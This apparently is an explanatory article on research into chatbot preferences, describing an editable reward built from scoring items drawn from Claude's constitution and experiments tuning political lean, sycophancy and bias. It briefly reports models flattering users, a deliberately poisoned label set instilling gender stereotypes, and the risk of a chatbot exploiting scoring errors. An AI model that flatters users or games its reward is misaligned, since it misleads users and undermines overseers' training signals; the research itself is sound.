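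Where people simply have different tastes, a chatbot could adapt to each user. Movva and colleagues would limit this to low-risk features such as formatting, because adapting to users' politics could put them in an echo chamber. The researchers could learn a rater's taste in formatting from fewer conversations by choosing those whose answers differed most in format. The drawback for users is that the developer must keep a record of their preferences.

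It is hard to decide whether a chatbot should adapt its advice about families to each user, since such advice is neither formatting nor party politics. A chatbot that adapts may never remind an ambitious user about their parents, while one that doesn't will give everyone the same emphasis, which someone has to choose.

Gaebler and colleagues propose a reward whose parts developers can read and edit. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Claude's constitution into 329 scoring items, each describing one behavior, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Many items rarely applied to their test questions, so they used 89 of them to save on grading. An answer's reward is a weighted sum of its scores:

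$$r = \sum_j w_j s_j$$

Here s is the answer's score on item j, and w is that item's weight. Suppose one item, with a weight of 0.6, measures attention to the user's goals, and another, with a weight of 0.2, measures attention to family. If Answer A scores 3 and 0 on them and Answer B scores 1 and 3, A wins by 1.8 to 1.2. If the developer raises the family weight to 0.5, B wins by 2.1 to 1.8, and anyone with access to the weights can see what changed.

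Gaebler and colleagues set the initial weights by having each of three open models score candidate answers and rank them using the constitution, then fitting the weights to the rankings. They then adjusted particular weights, picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and trained the same model on those answers with supervised fine-tuning.

The adjustments mostly had the intended effects. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering it on liberal ones moved all three models to the right, including on political topics left out of training. The resulting range of political positions was about as wide as that among existing chatbots. Raising the weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more harmful, and moved some of them slightly to the left. So the weights are largely but not completely independent.

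Gaebler and colleagues also used the weights to reduce sycophancy. They asked models to rate the same poem or argument after a user said they liked it and after a user said they disliked it. A larger penalty on the sycophancy item substantially narrowed the gap between the ratings but did not close it. The grader scores that item by comparing an answer with one written without the user's opinion in the prompt, because a model may agree with a user without flattering them.

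A limited set of scoring items can also block a bias that nobody has noticed. Gaebler and colleagues changed labels to increasingly favor stereotypical job recommendations for men and women. Chatbots trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, but those trained with rewards built from the scoring items mostly didn't. One item penalized treating men and women differently, but none recorded which group benefited, so the reward could not directly favor the stereotype.

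Editable weights have several drawbacks. The scores come from a language model, whose mistakes affect both the weights and the choice of training answers. Some of the retrained models did worse than the originals on tests of knowledge or following instructions. The experiments also used a fixed set of candidate answers. Gaebler and colleagues haven't tested how well the method would work under PPO, where a chatbot could learn to give answers that exploit errors in the scoring.

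The weights also make it easier to tilt a chatbot's politics on purpose, and outsiders will notice only if the developer publishes them. A developer can't adjust a behavior that no item covers. If there is no item about duties to parents, the reward can still favor or penalize family-centered advice through related items, and the developer would have to study the chatbot's answers to find out.
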